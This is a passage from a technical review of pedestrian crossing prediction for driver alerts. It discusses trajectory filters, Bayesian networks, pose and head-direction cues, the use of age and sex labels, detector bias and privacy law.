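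Making the sensor five times more accurate only halves the delay. The minimum drops from 18 frames to 13 with an error of 5 cm, and to 9 with an error of 2 cm. Real tracks are also harder than this example because the body speeds up and slows down with every step.

As calculated in the previous section, a driver at 50 km/h needs the prediction 0.65 s before the pedestrian leaves the kerb if the car's path is 3 metres from the kerb. The best system in the table leaves only 0.47 s. At that speed, a system that relies on positions must either warn about both men or warn too late about the one who crosses. At 30 km/h, 0.25 s is enough, so the system can wait longer before warning.

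Gentle stops are easier to recognise in time. Theisen, Bergen and colleagues (2025), in *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed*, cite an observation of real traffic in which pedestrians took 3.1 s to stop. At that rate, someone walking at 1.4 m/s starts slowing down 2.2 metres before the stopping point. The best possible system then needs 24 frames instead of 18, but still has 0.75 s left. Pedestrians who slow down late and sharply are harder to recognise in time. Someone who decelerates at 1 m/s² as late as possible, just under a metre from the kerb, leaves the system only a tenth of a second.

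### Early experiments with people stopping at the kerb

Dariu Gavrila's group, at the carmaker Daimler and the University of Amsterdam, tested this situation between 2011 and 2014. Their work is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the public datasets and neural networks that dominate the field, but few later experiments have isolated the question as well.

Keller, Hermes and Gavrila (2011), in *Will the pedestrian cross?*, built a system that classified pedestrians filmed from a car as walking or stopping, and compared it with a switching Kalman filter and with human observers. The human observers did best, followed by the new system and then the switching filter. Besides positions, the system used optical flow, the movement of every pixel inside the bounding box between consecutive frames, which captures swinging legs and a leaning torso.

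Keller and Gavrila (2014) extended the comparison to four methods, again with pedestrians who either stopped at the kerb or walked on. An ordinary Kalman filter and a switching one used only positions. The other two methods also used optical flow, and Schulz and Stiefelhagen (2015) describe them in *Pedestrian Intention Recognition using Latent dynamic Conditional Random Fields*. One searches a database for the recorded section of track that best matches the current one and uses what happened next as its prediction. The other learns how the flow patterns of walking and stopping develop and extrapolates them.

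All four methods did about equally well while the pedestrian walked steadily. Around the moment of stopping, the two that used optical flow placed the pedestrian 10 to 50 cm more accurately, for forecasts up to 0.77 s ahead. One would expect an error of about this size from ignoring the braking, since a constant-speed forecast in the kerb example is off by 30 cm after 0.77 s. The improvement is useful because, as Kooij and colleagues note, an error of 30 cm can change whether a pedestrian appears to be in the car's path. However, the flow-based methods took a hundred to a thousand times as long to compute as a Kalman filter.

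In *Pedestrians at the kerb*, Schmidt and Färber (2009) showed viewers videos of natural traffic scenes with different parts of the picture masked, and asked whether the pedestrian was about to cross. Viewers made more errors only when the pedestrian's trajectory was all they could see. People seem to get much of their advantage over the machines from watching the pedestrian's body rather than the path.

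### Adding the kerb and the approaching car

A switching filter detects a stop from the movement itself. Kooij and colleagues wanted to anticipate it by including the reasons a pedestrian might have for stopping. They added three conditions to the filter in a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities by probabilities and updates them with every frame:

- Is the situation critical? The network computes how close car and pedestrian would come if both kept their present speed and direction.
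- Has the pedestrian seen the car? A classifier estimates the direction of the head. Once the pedestrian has probably looked towards the car, the network treats the pedestrian as aware of it from then on.
- Is the pedestrian at the kerb? The network compares the distance to the kerb with the distance at which people in the training data stopped.

The network's transition probabilities depend on whether the situation is critical, whether the pedestrian has seen the car, and whether the pedestrian is arriving at the kerb. When all three conditions hold, the probability of switching from walking to standing is high, even if the pedestrian has not slowed down yet. If any condition is missing, the network predicts that the pedestrian will keep walking.

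The experiment used 58 sequences filmed at 16 frames a second, with four men as pedestrians at eight locations. The driver and pedestrians followed instructions, so nobody was in danger. The plain switching filter put the probability that the pedestrian was standing above one half only after he had reached the kerb and stopped. The full network did so a few frames earlier, and its forecasts one second ahead were up to 39 cm more accurate than the filter's.

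The gain varied widely between situations. Kooij and colleagues scored each method by the probability it had assigned to the pedestrian's actual position one second later. When the pedestrian saw the car and stopped, the full network assigned that position about 2.5 times as much probability as the plain filter did. When the pedestrian had not seen the car and walked into its path, the network did slightly worse than the plain filter, because some unclear head images suggested that he might have seen the car. When the pedestrian saw the car and crossed anyway, the network assigned less than half as much probability as the plain filter.

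Kooij and colleagues consider this last result useful because a surprising movement can reveal an anomaly and make the system fall back on a simpler strategy. For a driver alert, though, it is the most worrying case, because the network predicts that the pedestrian will wait while he is stepping into the road. The network's main benefit is fewer false alarms about people who have seen the car and will stop.

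The network took 200 milliseconds per frame on a desktop computer of the time, half of it to find the head and the kerb. That is two-thirds of the 0.3 s allowed for the whole system in the previous section. *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation* (Roth, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) later added the driver's awareness to this kind of model.

### Networks that learn to forecast

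A learned forecaster picks up regularities from thousands of recorded tracks, whereas engineers choose which conditions matter in the Bayesian network. The most common design is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. An encoder reads the past bounding boxes and, after each one, updates a list of numbers that summarises the track so far. A decoder then turns this summary into a series of future boxes. Training gradually adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the distance between the forecast boxes and the real ones.

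When a pedestrian might either stop or walk on, the single forecast with the smallest average error lies between the two outcomes and describes neither. *Action-based Contrastive Learning for Trajectory Prediction* (Halawa, Hellwich and Bideau, 2022) therefore uses a network that adds a random number to its summary of the past boxes before decoding, so that repeated runs give different plausible futures. Training also pushes the summaries of walking pedestrians closer together and further from those of standing pedestrians. After training, the network no longer needs the walking and standing labels and takes only the past boxes as input. With this extra training step, its forecasts beat earlier methods on JAAD, PIE and a third dataset filmed from a car.

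Forecasts that sample several possible futures often look better in papers than they would in a warning system, because a common metric scores only the sample closest to what the pedestrian actually did. Five samples that include both stopping and crossing will nearly always contain a good one. But a warning system has to decide whether to alert the driver, so it also needs an accurate probability for each future.

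Knittel and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the most probable forecast. They used nuScenes, a collection of recordings from self-driving cars, and had each method predict three seconds of movement from the previous one second of track. They also built a harder test, in which half of the pedestrians changed their movement so much that a constant-speed forecast was off by at least half a metre on average. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in metres.

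| | 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians, constant speed | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| All pedestrians, learned from tracks | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Harder test, constant speed | 0.36 | 0.88 | 1.47 |
| Harder test, learned from tracks | 0.31 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The learned forecaster was only 10 to 15% better than assuming constant speed. Most pedestrians walk steadily most of the time, which leaves little room for improvement on average. The gain was hardly larger on the harder test. This fits the kerb example, because the track contains very little information about a change in movement before it happens.

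Longer memory also adds little. *A data-driven approach for pedestrian intention estimation* (Völz, Behrendt and colleagues, 2016) used about 2,000 laser-scanner tracks of pedestrians near crosswalks in Stuttgart. A simple network given only five time steps correctly predicted whether the person would use the crosswalk 96.2% of the time, compared with 95.8% for a recurrent network with a longer memory. Völz and colleagues explain that pedestrians usually head for the crosswalk at a fairly clear moment, and that their earlier movements don't help predict it. All the methods did equally well within 3 metres of the crosswalk. Further away, the simple network identified 10 to 20% more of the crossing pedestrians than their older classifier.

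Trajectory forecasting and crossing prediction can also improve each other. In the PIE study, Rasouli and colleagues built a trajectory forecaster that beat earlier work by 26%, and adding an estimate of the pedestrian's intention improved it further. Rasouli, Rohani and Luo trained one network to predict both the pedestrian's future bounding boxes and whether they will cross, and report improvements of up to 22% for the boxes and 9% for crossing. Their network also receives the car's future motion over the forecast period, which is available from a self-driving car's plan but not in a car with a human driver. In recorded data, the car's future speed may also reveal whether the pedestrian crosses, since drivers slow down for people they expect to cross. The network would therefore need to be tested again without this input before being used for driver alerts.

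A forecast's error in metres is a poor guide to whether a car would have reacted correctly, because an error of half a metre across the kerb can cause a missed warning but is harmless along the pavement. Herman, Wagner and colleagues (2020) studied how human drivers respond in real encounters with pedestrians, used this to work out how an automated car should react, and designed a measure of prediction quality based on those reactions.

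### What recent work adds

The newest studies focus on how early a track becomes informative and how to combine it with other cues, more than on improving extrapolation. TrajFusionNet (2025), for example, feeds forecasts of the pedestrian's bounding boxes and the car's speed into a network that predicts whether the pedestrian will cross.

Theisen and colleagues measured the timing in virtual reality. Thirty-six people walked on an omnidirectional treadmill towards a series of two-lane roads and decided whether to cross in front of an approaching car. The car came into view when they were about 5.5 metres from the kerb, and those who crossed reached the kerb roughly 5.5 s later. The researchers then used the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well average walking speed separated the people who crossed from those who waited.

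In the first second, walking speed predicted crossing with a score of 0.53, hardly better than chance. Over the first three seconds, walking speed scored 0.64 and head turning 0.71. Walking speed became the better cue within about 2 metres of the kerb, and it scored 0.99 in the one second around the kerb crossing. A driver at 50 km/h whose path is half a metre from the kerb needs the prediction 2.4 s in advance, when walking speed was still a weak cue.

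The timing will differ on a real street because participants walked at 0.95 m/s, well below the usual pace, and the treadmill roughly doubled the time they took to stop. The study also found that people slowed slightly as they approached the road even when they went on to cross. This probably happens on real streets too, so a system that treats any slowing as a decision to wait would miss some crossings.

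### The pedestrian who stands still

Trajectory methods are weakest when a person is standing at the kerb. The track is then a single point with noise around it, and it looks the same whether the person is waiting for a gap, talking to a friend or about to step out. This also explains Vinkestijn and You's finding about PIE that people who later crossed were only slightly more likely than others to be moving towards the road four seconds beforehand.

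The calculation for the braking man also applies to a man who starts walking. If he sets off from the edge of the kerb with an acceleration of 1 m/s², a system that uses only positions needs at least 18 frames, or 0.6 s, to be reasonably sure that he has started. By then he is 18 cm into the road. The driver, whose car is travelling at 50 km/h and will pass 3 metres from the kerb, needed the prediction 0.65 s before the man set off. It therefore comes 1.25 s late, and the car covers another 17 metres in that time.

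Another approach is to track how the body moves instead of its position. Theisen and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people starting from standstill moved their head and shoulders forward 0.8 s before their ankle, and their knee 0.3 s before it. A predictor that detected the first shoulder movement would respond more than a second earlier than one that waits for the track to change.

Knittel and colleagues tried to show that images and joint positions improve forecasts of a pedestrian's path, but found no gain. On the harder test, the learned forecaster's error three seconds ahead was 1.25 metres using the track alone, 1.27 with images of the pedestrian added, and 1.26 with joint positions added. They attribute this result to the data. The nuScenes tracks have only two hand-labelled positions a second, and the researchers interpolated the rest. Together with smoothing in the original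 data, this made some tracks start moving before the pedestrian did in the video, so the tracks contained some information about future motion. The experiment therefore does not show how much images and joint positions could improve a forecast based on tracks.

Another approach is to forecast both possibilities, that the pedestrian keeps standing or steps out, and give each a probability. This describes the situation correctly, but if the pedestrian's track doesn't help predict which will happen, the best available estimate is how often people standing in such places step out. The system can refine that estimate with conditions like those Kooij and colleagues used, such as the distance to the kerb and whether the person has looked at the car.

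A driver-alert system that assumed everyone standing at the kerb might step out would alert the driver at nearly every bus stop. Knittel and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that planned this way would drive so cautiously that it made little progress.

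## Predicting from body pose, head direction, age and sex

The track of a pedestrian standing at the kerb contains almost no information, but the body often starts to move before the feet do. Pose-based predictors try to detect these movements from joint positions. Head direction can show even earlier that someone is checking the road. Age, sex and personality do not change during an encounter, but researchers have tested whether they help predict whether someone will cross or wait.

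### From an image to joint positions

A pose estimator is a neural network that locates body joints, called keypoints, in an image. It is trained on photographs in which people have marked the joints. For each kind of joint, such as the left knee, the network computes a map of the image with high values where that joint is likely to be. The location of the highest value becomes the keypoint, and the value itself serves as a confidence score.

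Top-down pose estimators start from a pedestrian's bounding box, scale the image inside it to a fixed size and find one set of joints. Their computing time grows with the number of pedestrians, and a box that cuts off the feet makes the estimated pose wrong. Bottom-up estimators find every joint in the whole image, then link the joints into people using the estimated direction of the limbs between them.

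Fang and López (2018), in *Is the Pedestrian going to Cross?*, used a bottom-up pose estimator but ran it only inside boxes from a separate detector and tracker. They had fine-tuned the detector on JAAD images, and it found pedestrians more reliably than the pose estimator did.

Most pose estimators return positions in the image, but some also estimate depth. Kim and colleagues used 14 three-dimensional keypoints for their warning system and left out the joints that hardly move when a person walks. They measured the pedestrian's speed at the hip because it is the centre of the body.

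### From joint positions to angles

Raw keypoint coordinates depend on the person's position in the image and distance from the camera. Most methods therefore divide distances between joints by the person's height in pixels, or use angles, which do not depend on size.

The angle at the knee, for example, comes from two lines, one from the knee to the hip (a) and one from the knee to the ankle (b):

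cos(knee angle) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Suppose the hip is at pixel position (100, 200), the knee at (104, 220) and the ankle at (96, 239). The angle at the knee is then 146°. A straight leg would give 180°, so the knee is bent by 34°, which is normal in mid-stride and unusual in someone standing still.

Lean is the angle between the vertical and the line from the middle of the hips to the middle of the shoulders. A camera measures it well only when the person leans sideways in the image, as someone on the pavement ahead does when leaning towards the road.

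Shoulder direction is estimated from how wide the shoulders appear relative to body height. For a person 1.7 metres tall with shoulders 0.4 metres wide, the ratio is 24% when they face the camera, 12% after they turn 60°, and almost zero when they are side-on. The pose estimator labels the left and right shoulders separately, which distinguishes a front view from a back view.

Fang and López computed all such quantities instead of choosing a few. They kept nine keypoints on the legs and shoulders. For each of the 36 pairs of keypoints, they computed the horizontal, vertical and straight-line distances and an angle. For each of the 84 triangles, they computed the three angles. That makes 396 numbers per frame, or 5,544 for a window of 14 frames.

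### Three kinds of classifier

Fang and López passed these numbers to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the left knee angle is below 150°. The trees' combined votes give the probability of crossing. The system recalculates this probability at every new frame, using the latest 14 frames.

A recurrent network processes the joints frame by frame, just as a trajectory forecaster processes bounding boxes. Its input is usually a plain list of joint coordinates, so it has to learn from the data that a knee connects to a hip.

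Graph networks have that connection built in. Each joint is a node, and each bone is a link between two nodes. In every layer, a joint's new values are a weighted sum of its own values and those of its neighbours:

new knee = w₁ × knee + w₂ × hip + w₃ × ankle

The network learns one set of weights for links towards the centre of the body and another for links away from it, and applies both sets to every joint. After one layer, the values at the knee include information about the hip and ankle, and after two, about the joints beyond those as well. Between these layers, the network combines each joint's values across neighbouring frames, which captures movements such as a swinging leg or a torso starting to tip forward.

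*STC-MGNet* (Li and Wang, 2026) uses a network of this kind with 19 keypoints and a window of 32 frames, about one second. It also learns which joints, frames and features to weight more heavily. It then uses the car's speed and images of the pedestrian to strengthen some of the pose features.

### What the pose experiments found

Fang and López were among the first to test predicting crossing from joint positions in video of ordinary traffic. They trained on the first 250 JAAD clips, tested on the rest, and used equal numbers of crossing and non-crossing samples, so guessing would score 0.50.

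| Input | One frame | 14 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the image inside the bounding box | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Angles and distances between joints | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The joints did far better than the image features, and combining the two added nothing useful. But the label described what the pedestrian was doing in the last frame of the window, and many of those pedestrians were already crossing. The accuracy of 0.88 therefore mostly measures how well the system recognised crossings rather than predicted them.

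A separate test of timing used 23 sequences. When people walked up to the kerb and straight on into the road, the system consistently predicted that they would continue. When people started from standing, it recognised the crossing reliably only about 0.25 s after the first leg started to move. A driver at 50 km/h whose path is 3 metres from the kerb needs the prediction 0.65 s before the first step, so it would come 0.9 s late.

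In *CAPformer*, Lorenzo, Alonso and colleagues (2021) tested how well pose predicts crossing. They used the 2021 benchmark and a transformer, a network that compares all the frames of a sequence with one another at once. They trained it on PIE with every combination of image, bounding box, keypoints and car speed, and averaged eight runs per combination that differed only in their random starting values.

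With keypoints alone, the network did no better than chance, with an F1 of zero and an area under the curve of 0.5 in all eight runs. Bounding boxes alone did little better, with an F1 of 0.16, and adding keypoints lowered it to 0.01. The average F1 was 0.716 with all four inputs and 0.726 without the keypoints.

In the last comparison, adding the keypoints did not improve a network that already had the other inputs. Lorenzo and colleagues conclude that pose information degrades their model, but the difference of 0.01 is no larger than the uncertainty of the averages, so this comparison does not support that conclusion.

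The vehicle's speed alone gave an F1 of 0.743, more than all four inputs together. Lorenzo and colleagues explain that drivers slow down or stop for people who cross, so a network given the vehicle's speed learns the driver's behaviour instead of the pedestrian's. Such a network does not help a driver who has not noticed the pedestrian and has not slowed down.

Five years later, Li and Wang got a very different result for pose alone on the same dataset:

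| Input (PIE) | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Pose and image | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Pose and car speed | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Pose, image and car speed | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The pose-only network had a much lower F1 than the full network. But the area under the curve is practically the same in every row, so pose alone ranked the pedestrians by risk about as well as all three inputs together. The pose-only network scored too many crossers below the threshold. A lower threshold would probably have recovered much of the difference in recall, but lowered precision somewhat.

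Pose did much worse on JAADbeh, which contains only pedestrians close to the road. With pose alone, recall was 0.96, precision was 0.63 and the area under the curve was 0.59. The network predicted that nearly everyone would cross, and it barely distinguished the pedestrians who crossed from those who didn't.

It is not clear why one team measured 0.50 and the other 0.89 for pose alone on PIE. Li and Wang used a window twice as long, a network designed around the skeleton, and different sampling. Lorenzo and colleagues used the keypoints supplied with the benchmark, a large share of which were missing.

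Neither experiment shows that pose improves on bounding boxes at the lead times a driver needs. In Li and Wang's comparison on PIE, TrEP, which uses only bounding boxes and the car's speed, has an area under the curve of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.87, against 0.88 and 0.78 for their own network. The figures probably come from separate papers with different test samples, so the comparison is rough. The 2026 successor to *TrajFusionNet* reports the best results yet on both PIE and JAAD. Its three branches use trajectories, scene images and a graph of the surrounding traffic, but no joint positions.

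Small gains are also hard to trust because results vary by chance between training runs. When Lorenzo and colleagues retrained one of their models from a different random starting point, its F1 on PIE rose from at most 0.75 to 0.81. They also retrained the benchmark's best model, which had a reported F1 of 0.77, and got 0.735 with one fixed starting point and 0.794 without fixing it. A gain of 0.02 from adding pose, measured in a single run, is therefore weak evidence that pose helps.

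Pose may be more useful for short forecasts. *MUSCLE-NET* (2026) describes a network that forecasts bounding boxes up to 1.5 s ahead and can weight its inputs differently at each stage. The design is based on the idea that pose helps refine small local movements, while the boxes determine the longer trend. This agrees with the timing results, in which the joints are much more informative about a step that is just beginning than about one still two seconds away.

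### How distance limits pose

An object's size in the image is its real size times the focal length, divided by the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 85 pixels tall at 20 metres and 43 pixels at 40 metres. The table also includes a torso 0.5 metres long and a head 0.18 metres wide. The last column gives the error in the estimated lean if one end of the torso is 2 pixels out of place.

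| Distance | Person | Torso | Head | Error in lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 170 px | 50 px | 18 px | 2° |
| 20 m | 85 px | 25 px | 9 px | 5° |
| 40 m | 43 px | 13 px | 5 px | 9° |

A person about to step off the kerb may lean forward by only a few degrees. A single frame can show this lean at 10 metres, but at 40 metres the measurement error is larger than the lean. A car at 50 km/h needs 39 metres to stop after an alert. Averaging over several frames reduces the error but delays the alert.

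Children reach the image-size limit at shorter distances than adults. A child 1.2 metres tall at 28 metres has about the same height in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 40 metres.

Doubling a camera's focal length doubles all the pixel sizes in the table, but the camera then covers only about half the width of the scene and can miss someone close to the car. A car could carry one camera of each kind. A camera on a pole at the crossing avoids the problem because its distance to the kerb stays the same.

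Fang and López trained their classifier only on unobstructed pedestrians whose boxes were at least 60 pixels wide. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person in mid-stride, who measures about 0.7 metres from front foot to back foot, is that wide only within 12 metres of the camera. A car at 50 km/h covers 12 metres in less than a second.

### What keypoint errors do to predictions

In a follow-up study, *Intention Recognition of Pedestrians and Cyclists by 2D Pose Estimation* (2019), Fang and López added random errors to the keypoints before classifying the test videos. They scaled each error to the distance between the keypoint and its nearest neighbour. For an ankle, whose nearest neighbour is the knee, a 20% error is about 4 pixels when the pedestrian is 20 metres away and 2 pixels at 40 metres.

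| Typical keypoint error | Accuracy, one frame | Accuracy, 14 frames |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The loss is modest, especially with 14 frames, partly because the classifier relied on overall posture. Its 25 most important features were all angles formed by three joints, most linking the shoulders with the legs or waist, so one misplaced ankle had little effect.

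However, the test was easier than real street conditions. Its errors were independent for each joint and frame, so they largely cancelled out over half a second. Real errors persist across frames. For example, a parked car can hide both legs for a whole second, and an estimator can confuse the left leg with the right for several frames in a row.

Real estimators also miss many joints entirely. Lorenzo and colleagues found that 79 to 84% of the keypoint values in the benchmark's JAAD data were missing, depending on whether the videos were for training, validation or testing. On PIE, 24 to 45% were missing. Distance probably explains part of the gap between the datasets, because JAAD includes many distant bystanders.

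Missing joints are more harmful than slightly misplaced ones. If the software stores a missing knee as position (0, 0), the knee appears to jump to the corner of the image and back. Designers can fill the gap from neighbouring frames or give the network the pose estimator's confidence scores, so it learns to ignore doubtful joints. Neither method helps when the estimator hasn't found the legs in any frame. Vinkestijn and You observe that this is common two to four seconds before the event, when some pedestrians are still small in the image. Pose is therefore often missing at the distances where a warning would help a driver most.

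### Where the head points

Head direction indicates crossing intent earlier than body pose does, because people who are walking turn their head and eyes towards a new direction before their body. Vinkestijn and You found that in the PIE videos, four seconds before the event, 73% of the people who later crossed had their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of those who did not. Of those who crossed, 34% were standing still at that point, compared with 64% of those who did not.

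These differences are large, but they would not justify an alert by themselves. On a street where 10% of the observed pedestrians cross in front of the car, a turned head raises the probability of crossing to only 18%, and a head that is not turned lowers it to about 5%. An alert for everyone with a turned head would be wrong more than four times in five.

A look at the traffic is hard to interpret because the pedestrian may then either cross or wait. People check the road because they want to cross, but many wait once they see a car. Kooij and colleagues built their network on the assumption that such people would wait, so it did badly when someone looked and crossed anyway.

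Looking has predicted crossing poorly when used as a simple yes-or-no cue. In the study that introduced JAAD's behaviour labels, Rasouli and colleagues trained networks to recognise from still images whether a pedestrian was walking and whether the person was looking at the traffic. The networks did this fairly well, with average precisions of 83% for walking and 80% for looking. But a classifier that used only these two cues predicted crossing correctly 39% of the time, and adding street width, signs and crosswalks raised this to 63%. Always predicting "will cross" would have been right 74% of the time, since 234 of the 315 pedestrians crossed.

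That experiment used single images, so it could not distinguish a first glance from the end of a long look. The timings Theisen and colleagues measured suggest that a warning system should rely on head direction early in an encounter and on movement once the pedestrian is near the kerb.

*FHPE-Net* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaced the full skeleton with three head angles: yaw (left or right), pitch (up or down) and roll (tilted to one side). The head often stays visible when a parked car hides the legs. Using these angles with bounding boxes, a map of the scene and the speed of the car carrying the camera, the model reached 90% accuracy on PIE. About 75% of the benchmark's PIE samples are non-crossers, so always predicting "will not cross" would score about 75%. Some of the gain above that surely comes from the car's speed.

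Yang and colleagues also took the absolute value of each angle before training, so the network receives the same yaw value for a head turned 60° to the left as for one turned 60° to the right, although only one of them may be facing the oncoming car. Keeping the sign of the yaw and combining it with the pedestrian's position would preserve that information.

Eye gaze gives slightly more information than head direction. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) reports a virtual-reality study of people walking near automated shuttles. Head direction improved path forecasts over motion alone, and eye gaze improved them further. The extra gain from gaze was largest when the pedestrian and shuttle met at an angle of 45° and small at 135°. The eyes move 20 to 40 milliseconds before the head, which is far too short a lead to matter for a driver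 alert. A car's camera also cannot measure gaze precisely, as a headset can, when a pedestrian's head is only 9 pixels wide.

Even head direction is hard to measure from a distance. If a head must be 25 pixels wide, as Wolf estimates, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels could measure its direction only up to about 7 metres away. Newer networks probably need fewer pixels, and Vinkestijn and You could evidently analyse the head direction of people in PIE four seconds ahead. A system that depends on head direction still needs a longer lens or a higher resolution than one that only tracks bounding boxes.

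The 27% of crossers in PIE whose heads were not turned to the road matter most for a driver alert. Some may have looked earlier or had a green light, but others, such as someone absorbed in a phone, may not know the car is there. A predictor that has learned to associate crossing with a turned head will give these people a lower risk. A safer design uses head direction to estimate separately whether the person is likely to cross and whether they have seen the car, and warns the driver earlier if a pedestrian near the road seems unaware of the car.

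### How age affects walking and gaps

The decline in walking speed with age is well documented. Knoblauch, Pietrucha and Nitzburg (1996), in *Field Studies of Pedestrian Walking Speed and Start-Up Time*, timed people at US crosswalks. Pedestrians under 65 averaged 1.51 m/s, and those 65 and over averaged 1.25 m/s. The slowest 15% of the older group walked at 0.97 m/s or less.

Age affects how early a driver needs the prediction. A younger pedestrian covers the 3 metres from the kerb to the car's path in 2.0 s and an older one in 2.4 s. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the system must predict the crossing about 0.8 s before the first step for the younger pedestrian and 0.4 s before it for the older one.

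Older pedestrians are in danger for longer because they cross more slowly. Crossing a 3.5-metre lane takes 2.3 s at the average walking speed of younger pedestrians, 2.8 s at the average for older pedestrians and 3.6 s at 0.97 m/s. Older pedestrians therefore need a longer gap in the traffic to cross safely, but they may not always wait for one.

Zhang, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Cross or Wait?*, studied which gaps people accept, using two linked simulators in which a driver in one met a pedestrian in the other. Each of the 32 pairs had 40 encounters, at zebra crossings and elsewhere, with the car 3 to 7 seconds away. Participants imagined they were in a hurry. The pedestrians crossed first in 836 of the 1,279 recorded encounters.

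The type of crossing and the car's arrival time were the two most important inputs in all three models whose inputs the researchers ranked. In a simple linear model, the pedestrian's sex came third. The pedestrians were all between 19 and 34, so the experiment provides no evidence about children or older people, for whom age probably matters most.

### What the labels add to a predictor

A model usually takes age and sex as categories. PIE, for example, divides people into children, young people, adults and seniors. The simplest encoding gives each category its own input, which is 1 for the person's category and 0 for the others. Larger networks convert each category into a short list of numbers that they learn during training. In the research datasets, human annotators supplied the age and sex labels. A car would need another classifier to estimate age and sex from the image, and any errors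 in the classifier's estimates would become errors in the predictor's input.

Zhang and colleagues trained their models with different sets of inputs to measure how the labels affect accuracy. The table shows the percentage of encounters in which each model correctly predicted whether the pedestrian would cross or wait.

| Inputs | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
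| Arrival time, waiting time, type of crossing | 85.5 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| The same, plus pedestrian's age and sex | 85.9 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| The same, plus driver's age and sex | 85.8 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| The same, plus both people's personality scores | 85.9 | 89.8 | 90.2 |

Adding only the pedestrian's age and sex improved two of the models by less than one percentage point and worsened the third by 2.5 points. Much of the improvement came with the personality scores, which measured how much each person seeks risk and new experiences and how much they value others' welfare relative to their own. The scores come from questionnaires, so a car could not obtain them for a pedestrian it encounters.

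Even the gain from personality is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues split the encounters into training and test sets at random, so the same 32 pairs almost certainly appear in both. A person's exact age, sex and two questionnaire scores together nearly identify that person, so the more flexible models may simply have learned how each participant tends to behave. Testing the models on people who were not in the training data would settle this.

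In *Sparse Pedestrian Character Learning for Trajectory Prediction*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested labels on real street video by adding them one at a time to a network that forecasts bounding boxes. The table gives the error, in squared pixels, in the position of the box's centre 1.5 s ahead, so lower is better.

| Label added | PIE | JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 285 | 542 |
| Walking or standing | 258 | 502 |
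| Gesture | 267 | 577 |
| Looking at traffic | 310 | 539 |
| Sex | 245 | 638 |
| Age | 255 | 509 |

Age improved the forecast slightly on both datasets. Sex improved it most on PIE but worsened it most on JAAD. Looking made the forecast worse on PIE and barely changed it on JAAD, which adds to the doubts about using looking as a yes-or-no cue.

The effects are small in practical terms. After taking the square root, the typical error with the sex label fell from 16.9 to 15.7 pixels on PIE and rose from 23.3 to 25.3 on JAAD. If men and women differ in how they walk in the same way everywhere, the label should not help on PIE, filmed in Toronto, and hurt on JAAD, filmed mostly in Ukraine. The difference could vary by place, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

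A further problem with JAAD is that its bystanders have no such labels, so Dong and colleagues marked them as "unknown". The label therefore also shows whether a person is a bystander, which is useful information that no car would have.

### Whom detectors miss

The dispute over personal traits starts at detection, before any prediction, because a pedestrian the detector misses has no track, pose or age label.

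Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, presumably in part because children fill fewer pixels. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found that detectors were less accurate for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin in a large collection of US driving videos. Neither the time of day nor obstructed views explained the gap.

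Critics of demographic inputs argue that age labels are a distraction while detectors miss so many children, and that engineers should first collect better training images. Supporters of labelling reply that nobody could have measured these gaps in detection without labels for age and skin tone. Both arguments are sound, because engineers can use labels on the test data to find unequal errors, and the predictor in the car can work without them.

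Few equivalent measurements exist for crossing predictors. Dong et al. and Zhang et al. report errors averaged over all pedestrians. A model could improve on average and still get worse for children, because they make up a small part of most street video.

### Whether a group average should set one person's risk

The case for using age is strongest for children. A careful driver slows down for a six-year-old standing still at the kerb, because small children sometimes run into the road without looking. A predictor with no information about age would treat the child like an adult at a bus stop. Age is also available when the track and the joints give no sign of intent.

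The main objection to age labels is that group averages hide large differences between individuals. In the US walking-speed study, the slowest 15% of pedestrians under 65 walked at or below 1.25 m/s, the average for the older group. Once someone is walking, a system can measure their speed and does not need the group average. Supporters can answer that this does not help with a person who is standing still.

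An age label can also lower a person's estimated probability of crossing. Suppose a system warns the driver when that probability reaches 30%. Two people at the kerb move in the same way, and the system estimates 32% for each from their movements and the scene. One is an older woman. If older people in the training videos waited more often, her age label might reduce her estimate to 28%. The driver would then get a warning about the other person but not about her, although she is more likely to die if the car hits her.

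Designers could let age raise the estimated risk but never lower it. This would keep the extra caution around children and remove the danger to the older woman, but it would cause more false alarms near schools. They could also use measured height instead of an age category to avoid guessing anyone's age. Height is still a stand-in for age, though, and short adults would trigger some of the extra alarms.

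The case for using sex as a predictor is much weaker. Its effect changed direction between PIE and JAAD, and nobody has suggested a safety reason for warning a driver later about a woman than about a man who is behaving the same way. Any difference in how men and women cross should show in their speed, their distance from the kerb or the gap they accept, which a system can measure directly.

### What privacy law says

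In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to street video when someone in it is identifiable, even if the car deletes the images within seconds. A company needs a legal basis for processing the video. For a safety system, this could be the company's legitimate interest in preventing collisions. The company may process only the data needed for that purpose.

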